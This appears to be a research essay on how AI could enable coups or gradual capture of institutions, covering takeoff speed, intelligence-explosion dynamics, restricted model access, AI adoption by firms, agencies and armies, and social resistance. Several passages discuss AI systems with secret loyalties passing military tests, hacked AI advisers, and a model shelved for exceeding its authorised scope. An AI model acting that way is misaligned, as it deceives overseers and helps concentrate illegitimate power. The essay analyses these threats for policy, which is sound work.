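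But the order can also reverse without any change in the forecast of takeoff speed. If the chance of a seizure in a slow takeoff were 9% instead of 3%, perhaps because a president could get loyal robots without an intelligence explosion, the total risk of seizure would be 9.3%, and it would outrank capture. If a seizure were instead twice as bad as capture because it was more likely to be permanent, it would deserve priority whenever the chance of a fast takeoff was above about 21%. When people give only their overall rankings, readers can't tell which of these assumptions they disagree about.

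Reading *Gradual Disempowerment* correctly, as an "even if" claim, also changes these estimates. Someone who raised her probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 60% would lower her estimate of the risk of capture only from 8.5% to 7%. If she mistakenly thought that capture required slow progress, she would set its risk in a fast takeoff at zero, and her new estimate would be 4%.

Uncertainty about speed favours safeguards that work against both seizures and captures, even if they work less well against each than a safeguard aimed at that danger alone. Suppose audits would prevent a third of seizures and no captures, while transparency would prevent a fifth of each. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, audits would reduce the total risk by 1.7 percentage points and transparency by about 2.7. Audits would do better only if the chance of a fast takeoff were above about 83%.

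## Whether rapid progress gives one actor a decisive lead

A plotter who wants to hack an army, or build one in secret, needs much better AI than everyone else has. Rapid progress gives one company or government such a large lead only if its rivals don't speed up at about the same time, and even then the lead may not last long. People who expect very rapid progress often assume that somebody will have this lead.

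### How months of delay turn into a gap

An actor's lead in capability is the time by which its rival trails multiplied by the rate of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, gives a rough sense of scale. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scores about 41 points higher than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The table shows the lead in points for three time lags and three rates of progress.

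| Rival's delay | Usual pace (15 points a year) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Four months | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| One year | 15 | 30 | 150 |

A company four months behind trails by 5 points at the usual pace of AI progress, but at ten times that pace it trails by 50 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and Astra.

The gap can close as quickly as it opened. Suppose the leader starts 5 points ahead, automates its research and becomes ten times as fast. After four months it has gained 50 points and its rival only 5, so the gap is 50. The rival has now reached the level at which the leader automated its research, and it speeds up too. If both keep up the new pace, the gap stays at 50 points. If the leader instead returns to its usual pace after the first four months, the rival catches up over the next four and the gap returns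 to 5. In that case, the gap exceeds 25 points for only about four and a half months.

The rival may not have to wait even that long if the leading company sells its best research model. Competitors can use that model to improve their own, which gives them some of the leader's speedup.

A rival that lags behind also has fewer AI workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI researchers the world could run is growing about 25-fold a year, because the chips available to run models increase 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold. If two companies follow that trend four months apart, the leader can run about three times as many AI researchers as its rival, even if progress never accelerates. That would be a big advantage in research but hardly enough to overpower a state.

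### What the feedback loop needs

A tenfold speed-up would probably have to come from AI improving its own software, since chip factories take years to build. Researchers measure such improvements by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Discoveries tend to get harder to make, so the speed-up depends on the return to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

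Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company do twice as much research on the same chips. If the first doubling takes four months and the return is 2, the second takes less than three months and the third takes two. With a return of 1, every doubling takes four months. With a return of one half, the next two doublings take eight and sixteen months, so the explosion ends almost immediately.

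Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the return might well be high enough for a runaway loop without more chips. They saw two other obstacles: training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive experiments. They thought AI researchers might find ways around both.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. Davidson's forecast in *AI-Enabled Coups* gave a 40% chance of three years' progress in the first four months. He therefore seems to consider a short burst at roughly ten times the usual pace about twice as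 likely as a full year at that pace, though the rival soon catches up after a short burst.

These estimates depend on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which nobody knows. To estimate that limit, the authors interviewed people about how much more efficient than a human brain AI might become. In the comments below the paper, one author agreed with a reader that the uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed, and that the model should give more weight to very dramatic intelligence explosions.

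Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a question that applies before full automation: are today's AI systems useful enough to keep the acceleration going even if companies stopped adding staff and chips? The loop passes this test if

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × improvement in AI from better algorithms > 1.

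The paper sets the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. It estimates that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Capabilities Index. To sustain the acceleration, those 7 points must in turn roughly triple research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% a point. The researchers think the engineers probably exaggerated. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

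The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more. The threshold is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough.

The tenfold figure may be too high, however. Progress that fast, together with the growth in chips, should have raised the best score by about 25 points a year, but the actual rise was 15.

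Cunningham and colleagues' figures also show that a tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve. To gain 50 points in four months from better algorithms alone, a company would have to raise efficiency about 2,000-fold. By comparison, researchers took from 2019 to 2026 to cut the computing needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

### Why the loop might fade

AI may automate the easy part of AI research first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and several observers think today's agents are picking only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one step but can't improve the other, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to make progress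 come in spurts, accelerating for a while and then stalling.

A shortage of chips could be harder to overcome. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and about 90% for experiments, so even a million AI researchers working nonstop would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Some algorithmic advances also help only in very large training runs. A company that relied on such advances would soon stop improving if it got no new chips, however good its methods were. But researchers may have found that kind of advance mainly because they expected to have more chips every year, and they might look for other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

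If the supply of chips limits AI progress, the company with the most chips pulls ahead, whether or not it was the first to automate its research. Its lead could be large and lasting even without an intelligence explosion.

None of these limits is certain to hold. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

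The kind of intelligence explosion may matter more than its speed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish an explosion in software alone from one that also improves chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion that expands chip production as well. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, since whoever starts it can use the chips it already has. A full-stack explosion would involve many countries and industries. It might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, so very fast progress doesn't necessarily favour a single actor.

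### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI companies already rely on AI for much of their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

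OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People remain central to the work, and agents that fail at about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks can't yet replace a laboratory's staff.

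The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR spent eleven weeks on confidential research, interviews and data from unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, but concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

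Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, a four-month delay now amounts to 6.5 to 15 points, up from 5. Even the top of that range is far below the 50 points in the tenfold case.

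METR's estimate warrants caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the most useful evidence and planned to sell shares to the public about two weeks later. Anthropic said it redacted details that might help competitors. That is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important claim, which is how much of the acceleration came from AI.

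Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of overall progress understates how much AI is speeding up research. Progress also depends on chips and data, which AI doesn't directly speed up, so research must have become much more than twice as fast. The argument seems right, but it also gives some reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up, because if a very large increase in research speed only doubles overall progress, chips and data must already be holding progress back considerably.

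The frontier as a whole shows no comparable jump. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose 17 points in thirteen months, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI, or its unreleased models may have improved faster than the ones the public can use. The true acceleration might also be near the bottom of METR's range. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which appeared before METR's findings, argues against the idea that self-improvement leads to a sudden takeoff.

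### Whether the leader is pulling away

A speedup at one company creates a lead only if others don't share it. OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI is doing more of their research. If the quotations in a personal blog post, *2027*, are accurate, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said much the same about Google in October.

The lead still changes quickly. On an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra were tied for first at 53 points on 7 September 2026, and by 29 September Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download were further behind. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap of about 12 points between that model and Opus 5.5 can't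 be added to the table above because Epoch uses a different scale, but it suggests that anyone who had to rely on downloadable models would be at a real disadvantage.

A month of rankings can't show what would happen in a much faster takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small gap in technical skill between companies could lead to a large gap in what their AI can do. They also suggest that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. A short lead might therefore matter long after rivals had caught up, as it does in the Apex story.

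Even a very large gap in test scores isn't necessarily a large gap in power. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first in areas where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere stays slow. In an Epoch AI podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil described mathematics as one input in a process with hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it alone would not produce a flood of new technologies. His colleague Matthew Barnett expected AI to have its main effects by doing ordinary work across the economy, and smaller effects through brilliant AI scientists.

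An early acceleration in AI progress may be narrow, and how much that limits a plotter depends on the plot. A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world needs AI that can run mines, factories and power stations. A small group trying to hack an army's drones mainly needs to be far better at finding flaws in software, a kind of task where early acceleration is most likely.

### Leads that come from restricted access

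Even without rapid progress, a company can also get ahead of the public by not releasing its best model. At the usual pace, holding a model back for a year leaves outsiders 15 points behind.

OpenAI and Google both restricted access to new models in 2026. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users following within days. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

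OpenAI went further with a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These cases show that a company can decide, largely by itself, who gets a dangerous capability. With Astra, most customers soon got the model but not the skills most useful for hacking an army. The companies had respectable safety reasons for these limits, and *AI-Enabled Coups* expects exclusive access to arise for such reasons.

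The cases do not show that any company was far ahead of its competitors. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each restrict their best systems to a few chosen users, several small groups have exclusive access, but none necessarily has a lead over the others. The cases also do not show that executives kept the models for their own use. GPT-6.1 Astra would also be poorly suited to a power grab, because a plotter needs a system that follows instructions.

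Access to AI inside the companies still seems fairly broad. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, while the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Researchers typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Executives would find it hard to take away such valuable tools while they still need the people who use them.

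The two kinds of lead call for different remedies. Breaking up a monopoly on chips might keep rival laboratories close in capability, but it wouldn't help a court or a newspaper that had no access to their best models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Wider access is clearly risky when the capability is hacking, but a company could give it to trusted defenders, including some outside the government, before releasing it to everyone.

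### What would settle the question

The most useful measurement would compare several companies' best models on the same date, including unreleased ones. Suppose the leader gained 45 points in a year, three times the usual rate. If its nearest rival stayed within 5 points throughout, rapid progress would not have produced a large lead. If the gap grew to 15 points or more, the multiplication in the table would be a good guide, and a tenfold acceleration would be much more worrying.

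Companies could also reveal a lot about the feedback loop without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour. An easy way to find out whether chips are the bottleneck is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra researchers would add little without extra chips, automating research should give a company only a modest advantage.

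Comparing when companies finish their models with when they release them would show how much of a lead comes from secrecy. An outside auditor could record when a model first reached a given score inside the company, when selected customers got access and when the public did. If those delays grew from weeks to a year while rival laboratories remained equally capable, the danger would come from restricted access, and slowing research would not remove it.

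Testers could then measure how much a lead helps in a conflict by having the newest model attack a simulated military network defended by a model 5, 15 or 50 points behind. The defenders would get the time and staff that a real army would have. If a defender 15 points behind usually held out, a plotter would need a much longer lead than any company appears to have had in 2026. If a defender 5 points behind usually lost, a few months' lead at the ordinary pace could be enough.

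## How quickly AI enters governments, armed forces and firms

Slow adoption of AI makes some coups harder, although people usually associate it with gradual capture. For example, a company with far better AI than anyone else can't hack an army's robots if the army hasn't deployed any. Slow adoption makes gradual capture harder too, since a ministry can't come to depend on software it hasn't installed. But it also leaves courts, legislatures and newspapers with worse AI than the developers have, which makes other power grabs easier.

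### What has to be in use already

Davidson and colleagues describe four military routes to a coup, and only the secret build-up of force works without autonomous weapons in the state's own army. They usually imagine a company taking this route, but they also suggest that a head of state or a general could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard.

Exclusive access to the best AI can be dangerous even if nobody else has deployed any. A president with private AI systems working as strategists and lawyers could use their advice against a government that does not yet use AI.

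| Route | What must already be in use | Effect of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Coup through a flawed command structure, secret loyalties or hacking | Autonomous weapons in a substantial part of the army | Prevents it until the weapons arrive |
| Coup through a secret build-up of force | Factories and robots that the plotter controls | Little protection, and inspectors may have older tools |
| Coup through a hacked AI adviser | One adviser that most officers trust | Prevents it, but officers may adopt advisers long before robots |
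| Executive coup after backsliding | At a minimum, AI that advises the leader | Leaves officials in place who can refuse orders |
| Capture through lost economic leverage | AI in nearly all jobs | Delays it |
| Capture through biased AI advisers | AI that citizens, officials and journalists rely on | Delays it |

Someone who expects slow diffusion should therefore worry less about capture and about most of the coups in the table. The main exception is the secret build-up, which requires very rapid progress inside one company.

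### When AI improves faster than institutions adopt it

When frontier AI improves quickly but spreads slowly, developers have much more capable models than everyone else. Suppose a developer keeps a new model to itself for four months, and a court system then takes two years to approve and install it. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, the court will be 35 points behind the best model when it starts using its own, which is most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If progress were twice as fast, the court would be 70 points behind. Releasing the model immediately would reduce the 35-point gap by only 5 points, so a slow institution has more to gain from approving and installing models faster than from persuading developers to release them sooner.

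Slow adoption of AI can hinder a power grab or help one, depending on the institution. If an army takes ten years to get robots, a plotter still has to persuade soldiers during that time, but a court that is as slow to get good AI may be unable to check what the government's AI is doing. Davidson and colleagues therefore want some users to get powerful AI early. They recommend using the best hacking systems to strengthen the defences of governments and essential infrastructure before those systems spread widely, and giving legislators and auditors access to AI that can plan and analyse. They also want more oversight of weapons.

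In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar suggested that competition will probably push companies and countries harder towards military and research AI than towards tools that help people understand events. If so, journalists could get the tools they need only after the AI systems they have to investigate have arrived.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Hadshar, doubted that people would let AI filter their news, because most don't trust it. Hadshar replied that one could have said the same about the internet, and that people may have to use AI to keep up. She accepted that if AI advisers were blatantly unreliable, people might avoid them and escape the worst outcomes. Capture through biased advisers therefore requires a bias large enough to matter but small enough that people keep using the adviser.

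### How far firms have got

According to the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of American firms using AI was 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. A firm counts if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, so a plumber who asked a chatbot to write an advert counts as much as a bank that has automated its lending. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% among retailers.

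Adoption has risen steadily since then. Tu-Uyen Tran's article for the Minneapolis Fed, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), puts it at 22% at the end of July. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the results of every round of the survey, which show adoption rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Growth was somewhat faster in the second half of that period, but at the average pace, half of all firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

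Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the answers of firms with at least 250 employees. About 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025, and around 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Most of that increase presumably came from the new wording. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order. The next result was 24.2%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused respondents much.

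Other measures give much higher numbers. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), Jeffrey Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. According to TechInformed, a survey of senior executives suggested that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for an AI product or service at more than half by September 2026.

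These figures can all be roughly right, because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, and some workers use it without any decision by their employer. But a writer can make AI seem ubiquitous by citing 78%, or rare by citing 18%, for nearly the same month.

How much firms depend on AI matters more for capture, but none of the figures measures it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Two thirds of users relied on it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Tran adds that about half of the firms using AI didn't seem to use it for any specified task. Employees can still go on strike if their firm has bought AI but needs them, so these figures suggest that American workers have lost very little leverage.

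AI agents could change this faster than chatbots because they do whole pieces of work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. It defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations.

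If large companies keep widening their lead in AI adoption, they could gain influence over smaller ones well before AI replaces most workers. However, managers have overestimated how quickly AI would reduce their workforces. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported in 2026 that it had.

Firms that don't use AI seldom give its price as the reason, and cost ranked last among their reasons in a New York Fed survey from August 2026. More than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills. This is some reason to expect firms to adopt AI in bursts. Few of these firms would start using AI because of a price cut, but many might do so within a year or two if they all came to regard a model as accurate and secure.

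### How far government offices have got

The best official figures on the American government's use of AI come from inventories that federal agencies must compile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that eleven agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 over the same period.

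The government-wide list of AI uses roughly doubled again the next year, from 1,757 to 3,611 across 56 agencies. Only 1,818 of those were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and the rest were at other stages of development. The law requires agencies to report their AI uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), so some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping.

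A count of uses is also a weak measure of power, because a tool that summarises meetings counts the same as one that chooses whom to investigate. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 uses that support law enforcement at the Department of Justice (54% of that department's list) and 86 at Homeland Security (36%). Most of these may be harmless, but cheap AI labour in law enforcement would help a leader who wanted to use existing legal powers selectively against opponents. A doubling of uses there would therefore matter more than a doubling in weather forecasting.

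The way agencies buy AI also affects how well they understand it. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) distinguishes purchases initiated by an agency from those initiated by a vendor. An agency that starts with its own problem has to work out what the system should do and how to test it, but one that starts with a vendor's offer may skip that step. If it does so often enough, the vendor will end up knowing more about the agency's work than the agency does. Agencies' use of AI had been doubling every year, but the report's title suggests that they had not yet done enough to learn from earlier purchases.

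### How far armed forces have got

The inventories contain little about the armed forces, because the Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses of AI. The department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before the department develops them and again before it fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

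In July 2025 the department also awarded contracts for general-purpose AI, worth up to $200 million each, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Davidson and colleagues recommend using several suppliers as one safeguard, since a single supplier could more easily hide a secret loyalty in the whole force.

In February 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over whether the department could use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Within a day OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits.

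The episode partly supports Hadshar's view that a single company can't do much to stop a determined head of state, because he can buy from another. But if OpenAI's limits are as strict as it claims, the government did not escape such limits by changing supplier. The six months may be the most informative detail, because they suggest that the department already found the software awkward to remove. A company that could withdraw a system the army needed would have influence over the army that no voter had approved, even if it used that influence well.

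Existing military AI is still far from being able to replace soldiers. A drone that can find and hit a vehicle can't guard a ministry, search a building or decide what to do about a crowd. Anthropic argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that existing military AI only followed instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. They thought such systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. They cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 once mass-produced, but accepted that robots needed significant technical progress before they could match people at every task.

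Officers could come to rely on AI advice long before armies use robot soldiers, because it requires no robots and probably no change to weapons policy. A coup through a hacked AI adviser may therefore become possible years before one that needs robot soldiers.

### Would slow procurement protect us?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi put it to Hadshar that stories about AI coups seem to assume armies will install AI too quickly for anyone to check it properly, when armies are notoriously slow to buy new technology. Existing suppliers don't want to be replaced, procurement takes years, and people resist technology they don't understand.

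Hadshar agreed that procurement can be very slow but pointed out that it sometimes isn't. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years, largely because the Americans feared that the Nazis would get the bomb first. She expects similar competition to drive military adoption of AI, but conceded that if China adopts it slowly, the United States may too.

She also said that she worries more when bureaucracy and suspicion slow adoption, because an army then has no habit of vetting new technology. She therefore prefers a medium pace to "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast".

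Whether Hadshar is right depends on what an army does while adoption is slow. If it spends eight years testing prototypes, arguing about the chain of command and training inspectors, the delay is a safeguard, and much of that work would still be useful if the army later had to rush. If it spends those years on paperwork and lobbying, it will have nobody who knows what to look for when a war scare comes. Hadshar assumes the second kind of delay without giving evidence. The American record fits both, since Directive 3000.09 requires serious reviews but allows officials to skip them in an emergency.

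An army that vets AI well might still start too late. Davidson and colleagues point out that a company's internal AI systems could already be secretly loyal long before the army considers buying AI, and could put a great deal of effort into passing the army's tests. Good procurement would still catch command structures with obvious flaws, but it could do little about a problem that began inside the supplier unless inspectors could also examine the supplier's earlier models.

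Partial adoption also offers limited protection, because a coup may need only a small force. Suppose an army of 500,000 replaces 2% of its troops with machines. An official could truthfully call that a cautious trial, but 10,000 machines near the capital, all obeying one person, would far outnumber the few dozen soldiers who carried out some historical coups. The same machines spread along a distant border, under several commanders, would be much less useful to a plotter.

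### What to watch

The most useful measure for firms and ministries would be how long they could manage without AI. A tax office could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and record what share of its usual work staff still completed. If that share fell from 90% to 20% over five years, the supplier would have gained power over the office that a list of AI uses would not show. Firms could report how many of their AI-run functions no employee could take over.

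A second measure would compare the AI that different institutions use. An independent body could record, on the same day each year, how far the best models available to the courts, the legislature, large newspapers and the army trailed the best model inside any AI company. Slow diffusion would be fairly reassuring if the army were three years behind and the courts six months, but alarming if those figures were reversed.

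For armed forces, the number of autonomous weapons matters less than where they are and who commands them. A legislature could ask how many armed machines near the capital can operate without a human crew, and how many people would have to approve an order before they moved. It could also ask which company's models helped to design them, because weapons from different makers may share a hidden flaw if the makers all rely on one AI developer.

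To detect the sudden rush that Hadshar fears, the legislature would need to compare spending on military AI with spending on checking it. If purchases and the number of qualified testers both grew by about 20% a year, the army would be following something like her medium pace. It would be rushing in the way she fears if purchases stayed flat for six years and then rose tenfold in one, while the testing staff stayed the same size and officials waived most reviews.

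## Whether slower change ends in capture or in successful resistance

Slow AI progress gives voters, judges and rival companies years to notice a problem and respond. If they use that time well, both a coup and the gradual capture of institutions become less likely, so progress that is too slow for a coup does not necessarily lead to capture.

How well people use the extra time could matter as much as the speed of AI progress. In the invented example earlier, capture was a larger risk than seizure (8.5% against 5.1%), mostly because of captures in a slow takeoff. If people prevented half of those slow-takeoff captures, the total risk of capture would fall to 5%, slightly below the risk of seizure, with no change in the forecast of AI progress.

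### Why power might stay distributed

The 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration sets out the hopeful case, which rests partly on technology. A weak or short-lived feedback loop in AI research would let slower companies catch up. More companies could also afford to compete at the frontier if more of the improvement came from running a finished model for longer on each question, and less from enormous training runs.

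Competition would then help ordinary users, because companies would have to keep selling them better models. A local newspaper with a good model might be able to investigate a ministry in a way that only a large organisation can today. AI might also make it easier to find out what citizens want, and it might be only moderately good at persuasion. Doubts about whether AI does what it is told could deter plotters, but could also discourage firms and armies from installing it.

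The rest of the case is that people who have power now will try hard to keep it. They include voters, campaign groups, journalists and most of the rich, who stand to lose if one small group takes control. 80,000 Hours adds the condition that these people must be able to tell what is going on. This argument covers more routes to a power grab than the technical one, since an alert legislature could oppose both a company with a large lead and a president who wanted obedient robots.

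### Jedlička's case for conflict

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual decline, such as Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk and the gradual disempowerment paper, leave out most of the resistance. He says both describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as when a company uses its profits to lobby for rules that increase its profits, and omit feedback that counteracts harmful changes. For instance, job losses might lead to strikes, which might slow automation.

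He blames the omission on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers a metaphor, taken from a history of warfare, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it. He had already complained in a seminar abstract, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?* (2025), that models of AI progress often underestimate the chance that progress will slow, stop or reverse.

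People respond to what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. Jedlička thinks it matters less whether AI caused a round of layoffs than whether the public blames AI for them.

His historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. His recent examples include hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' contract dispute of 2023. He expects highly skilled workers to organise better than earlier victims of automation, but accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Although these cases are good evidence that people will resist, they give little reason to expect the resistance to succeed.

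Jedlička imagines a bloc of people who have lost work or independence facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI companies. If the loyalists won, a few companies could dominate a country and have a good deal of popular support.

He also expects people to become attached to AI systems while resenting any that limit their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. The #Keep4o campaign, in which ChatGPT users protested against losing the GPT-4o model, seems to have involved both attachment and reactance. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who valued the model as a tool or a companion, and suggests that the loss of choice turned their disappointment into a collective protest about rights. These users were demanding to keep an AI product, so popular revolts over AI may not always oppose it.

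Countries will probably respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control the technology and what people hear about it. Early choices may also be hard to undo, much as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a contest between incompatible railway gauges.

### What Kulveit and colleagues say about resistance

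Jedlička's claim that feedback in both accounts takes "exclusively" the reinforcing form is too strong for the account by Kulveit and colleagues, who ask in their summary whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution as existing restraints, and devote a section to the objection that the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. They argue that these restraints weaken as AI replaces the people who apply them.

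Kulveit and colleagues also argue that successful resistance can backfire. Suppose voters who have lost their jobs win generous payments, funded by a tax on AI profits. They then depend less on the companies but more on the government, which now depends less on them. The paper describes this as shifting the burden, since the remedy for a failing economy relies more on a state that is under the same pressures.

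They expect rules that limit AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them. They also consider differences between countries, which Jedlička suggests they ignore. They worry that some countries will hold back to protect their citizens' influence, and that the most powerful economies will then be the ones where citizens have the least influence.

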